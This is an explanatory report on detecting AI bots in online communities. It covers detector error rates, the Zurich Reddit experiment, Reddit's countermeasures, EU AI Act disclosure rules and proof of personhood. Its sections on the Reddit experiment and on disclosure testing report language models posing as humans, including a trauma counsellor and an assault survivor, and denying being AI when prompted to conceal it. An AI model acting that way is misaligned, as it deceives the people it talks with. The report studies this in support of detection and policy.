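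Combining judges' verdicts can reduce accuracy even when their errors are independent. In 2024, transcript readers agreed with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on little more than half of verdicts, which Rathi and colleagues took to mean that the judges' errors were uncorrelated. But the readers and both models scored below 50%, so a vote among the three would probably have been even less accurate. Rathi and colleagues also suggest testing whether seeing an AI's verdict changes a reader's own. This matters for human review, because paying a moderator provides no extra check if the moderator simply accepts the detector's verdict.

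A platform could also question suspicious accounts. It is unclear from comparisons between live interrogators and transcript readers how much this would help, though unusual questions may work better than small talk. In this example, 85% of the accounts flagged by GPTZero would belong to people, who would have to answer strange questions to keep using the site. The operator of an automated account could also have a person answer the questions.

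### Bots in public discussions

The best-known field case is an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on r/changemyview, a Reddit community of 3.8 million members where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. For months, the researchers posted comments written by language models without telling anyone, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. The moderators made the experiment public in 2025.

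In different comments, the models claimed to be a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To personalise the replies, the researchers used another language model to infer each recipient's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The experiment went ahead despite community rules that banned bots and required people to disclose AI-written comments.

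Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected "many of these fake accounts" and had banned all of them. He didn't say how many it had found, or whether it had found them before the moderators' announcement. The case shows that undisclosed machines could take part for months in a large community whose rules prohibited them. It doesn't measure how well readers can spot bots, because nobody asked them for a verdict and some may have been suspicious but said nothing. The researchers said a university ethics committee had approved the work and that it could help communities defend themselves against malicious uses. Lee called their actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

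Reddit has since said that it uses language models to look for suspicious activity, including subtle coordination between accounts, from the moment someone creates an account, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Its systems removed 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit's GEO crackdown could raise the stakes for AI visibility strategies*. Both articles say users' exposure to spam fell by 20%, but Engadget compares it with the previous three months and EMARKETER with the previous year. PPC Land also mentions the removal of 100,000 accounts a day.

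These figures come from Reddit itself and measure how much it removes, so they are weak evidence of how accurate its detection is. Removals could rise because detection has improved, because there are more bots, or because the system is removing more people by mistake. People also write spam, so a removed comment wasn't necessarily written by a machine. To measure accuracy, Reddit would need a random sample of accounts, including ones it had not flagged, and a reliable way to tell whether a person or a bot ran each one. Telling them apart is difficult because the best-disguised bots are the most likely to be mislabelled as human.

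Digg, a Reddit competitor, shut down in March 2026 after failing to control bots, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

Judges in the experiments often mistook people for machines, and in 2024 GPT-4 did so for about two thirds of the human witnesses.

The clues that the 2024 readers relied on suggest who is most likely to be mistaken for a machine. A careful writer could be flagged for good grammar, and someone trying to sound casual could be flagged for misplaced slang. People who learned English mainly in a classroom may write more formally in chat than native speakers, so they are an obvious group to test separately. The participants in these experiments were mostly American students or online volunteers, so their average error rates can't show how often a detector would misjudge other groups.

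Detectors can also make errors when the setting changes. For example, the trait formula of Hasan and colleagues rated the average human patient as probably a machine. A platform that set its cut-off using students' chat and then used it on a medical forum could flag most of the patients as machines.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the platform does next. A wrongly banned person may lose years of posts and contacts, whereas a request for verification may take a minute. A detector whose flags are mostly wrong could be acceptable for choosing whom to verify but not for bans. Even so, in the first example the platform would send requests to 215,000 people, and those with an unusual style would receive them repeatedly. The platform should therefore measure false alarms separately for different languages, communities and kinds of writing, using accounts it knows to be human.

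### Asking a machine to disclose what it is

A platform would have less to detect if language models admitted to being machines. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, propose that a model should always do so when sincerely asked, even while playing a role. It could answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?" but would have to answer no to "Are you a human?"

They tested whether current models do this. Six models received 20 versions of the question under 35 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. Each pairing of question and prompt was repeated ten times, for a total of 7,000 text exchanges per model. GPT-4o classified each reply as a clear disclosure, an ambiguous answer or a denial, and only a clear disclosure counted as a success.

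| Instructions to the model | Text disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost 100% for most models |
| Play a named person, such as a 20-year-old called Jane | Under 50% for most models |
| Play the person and never admit to being an AI | Below 1.5% for every model |

Telling models to stay in character, without mentioning AI, also reduced disclosure below the level for ordinary role-play. When the researchers added "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the prompts, models told to conceal their identity still disclosed it less than 25% of the time. The persona witnesses in Jones and Bergen's paired test were similarly told to conceal what they were, so asking them directly whether they were AI would probably have achieved little.

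Each exchange was in English and consisted of one question and one answer, so the test can't show whether a model would disclose that it is a machine if someone kept asking. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, so rates measured in one may not apply to the other. Gausen and colleagues suggest training models to treat disclosure as a rule that a developer's instructions can't override, or adding a filter that catches evasive answers. They advise against a fixed code phrase that would always reveal a machine, because attackers would know which response to remove.

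The proposal's main weakness is that someone has to think to ask whether the other party is a machine. Victims of a convincing scam may never ask, and someone reading an old thread cannot. A platform could ask on readers' behalf, but getting an honest answer would still depend on the operator using a model that discloses reliably.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

European law now requires disclosure of AI in many cases, even if nobody asks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, Article 50 of the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026. Under it, providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed, must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI.

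In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) lists "AI bots on social networks and media" among the systems covered. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI by their first interaction. The system must also disclose this if someone asks or seems likely to be confused. Systems that are obviously AI are exempt, but only when an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt. A machine-readable mark that users can't see does not meet the requirement.

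Article 50(2) separately requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Systems that were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that this delay does not apply to the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI. Companies that break the transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update enforcement begins as the Digital Omnibus reshapes the timeline*.

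The duty to disclose an interaction protects Ana more than Ben. She is talking to the system, so she is entitled to know what it is. Ben only sees its output, so he is not interacting with it directly, and the European Commission treats such cases as outside this duty. A separate rule requires organisations to label AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it or taken editorial responsibility. That would cover some of what Ben reads, but little casual conversation.

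Other cases fall outside the rules on interaction. A person who copies a model's reply into a thread is the one communicating, so the system's provider doesn't have to make a disclosure there. The definition of AI excludes simple rule-based reply programs, so a bot like ELIZA may not count. Systems developed and used only for scientific research are also exempt. The European Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in speech.

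A platform that only hosts other people's AI-generated content is not responsible for disclosure under the AI Act, although the European Commission strongly encourages it to preserve labels and help users detect such content. Other laws may require more. Article 50's main weakness as a defence against hidden bots is that it relies on companies and operators to cooperate. Someone using bots for fraud is already willing to break the law, and the authorities have to find the bot before they can impose a fine.

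### Proof of personhood

The remaining option is to ask people for evidence that they are human. Proof of personhood is a check or credential that shows a real person is behind an account, ideally without revealing who. It doesn't depend on how the person writes, so a formal style need not count against anyone who can complete the check.

Reddit introduced a limited form of this in 2026. It planned to verify that users were human without requiring their real-world identity, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. Since 31 March, permitted automated accounts have carried an "[App]" label on their profiles. The company also considered biometric checks such as Face ID, according to the OECD's *Reddit Plans Biometric Verification to Combat AI Bots* (2026).

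PYMNTS reports that Reddit asks an account to verify that it is human only when signals such as posting speed or patterns of activity suggest automation. This spares most people the inconvenience and a possible loss of privacy, but the check can't catch a bot that the detector has missed. If the detector caught 77.4% of machine accounts, the other 22.6% would not be asked to verify.

Verifying everyone would close that gap, but it would exclude people who can't or won't complete the check. The check would also have to prevent one person from verifying hundreds of accounts. A face scan on a phone shows that somebody is present, but doesn't by itself show whether that person has already verified another account.

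Even a perfect check establishes only who was present at the time, not who writes the messages afterwards. A verified person can connect a language model to the account, paste in its replies or sell the account to someone else. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) describes how a company could buy an old Reddit account, post a fake recommendation and raise its visibility with about 40 cents' worth of purchased votes. Repeating the check would make a sold account less useful, but the original owner could still pass it and let a machine write the messages.
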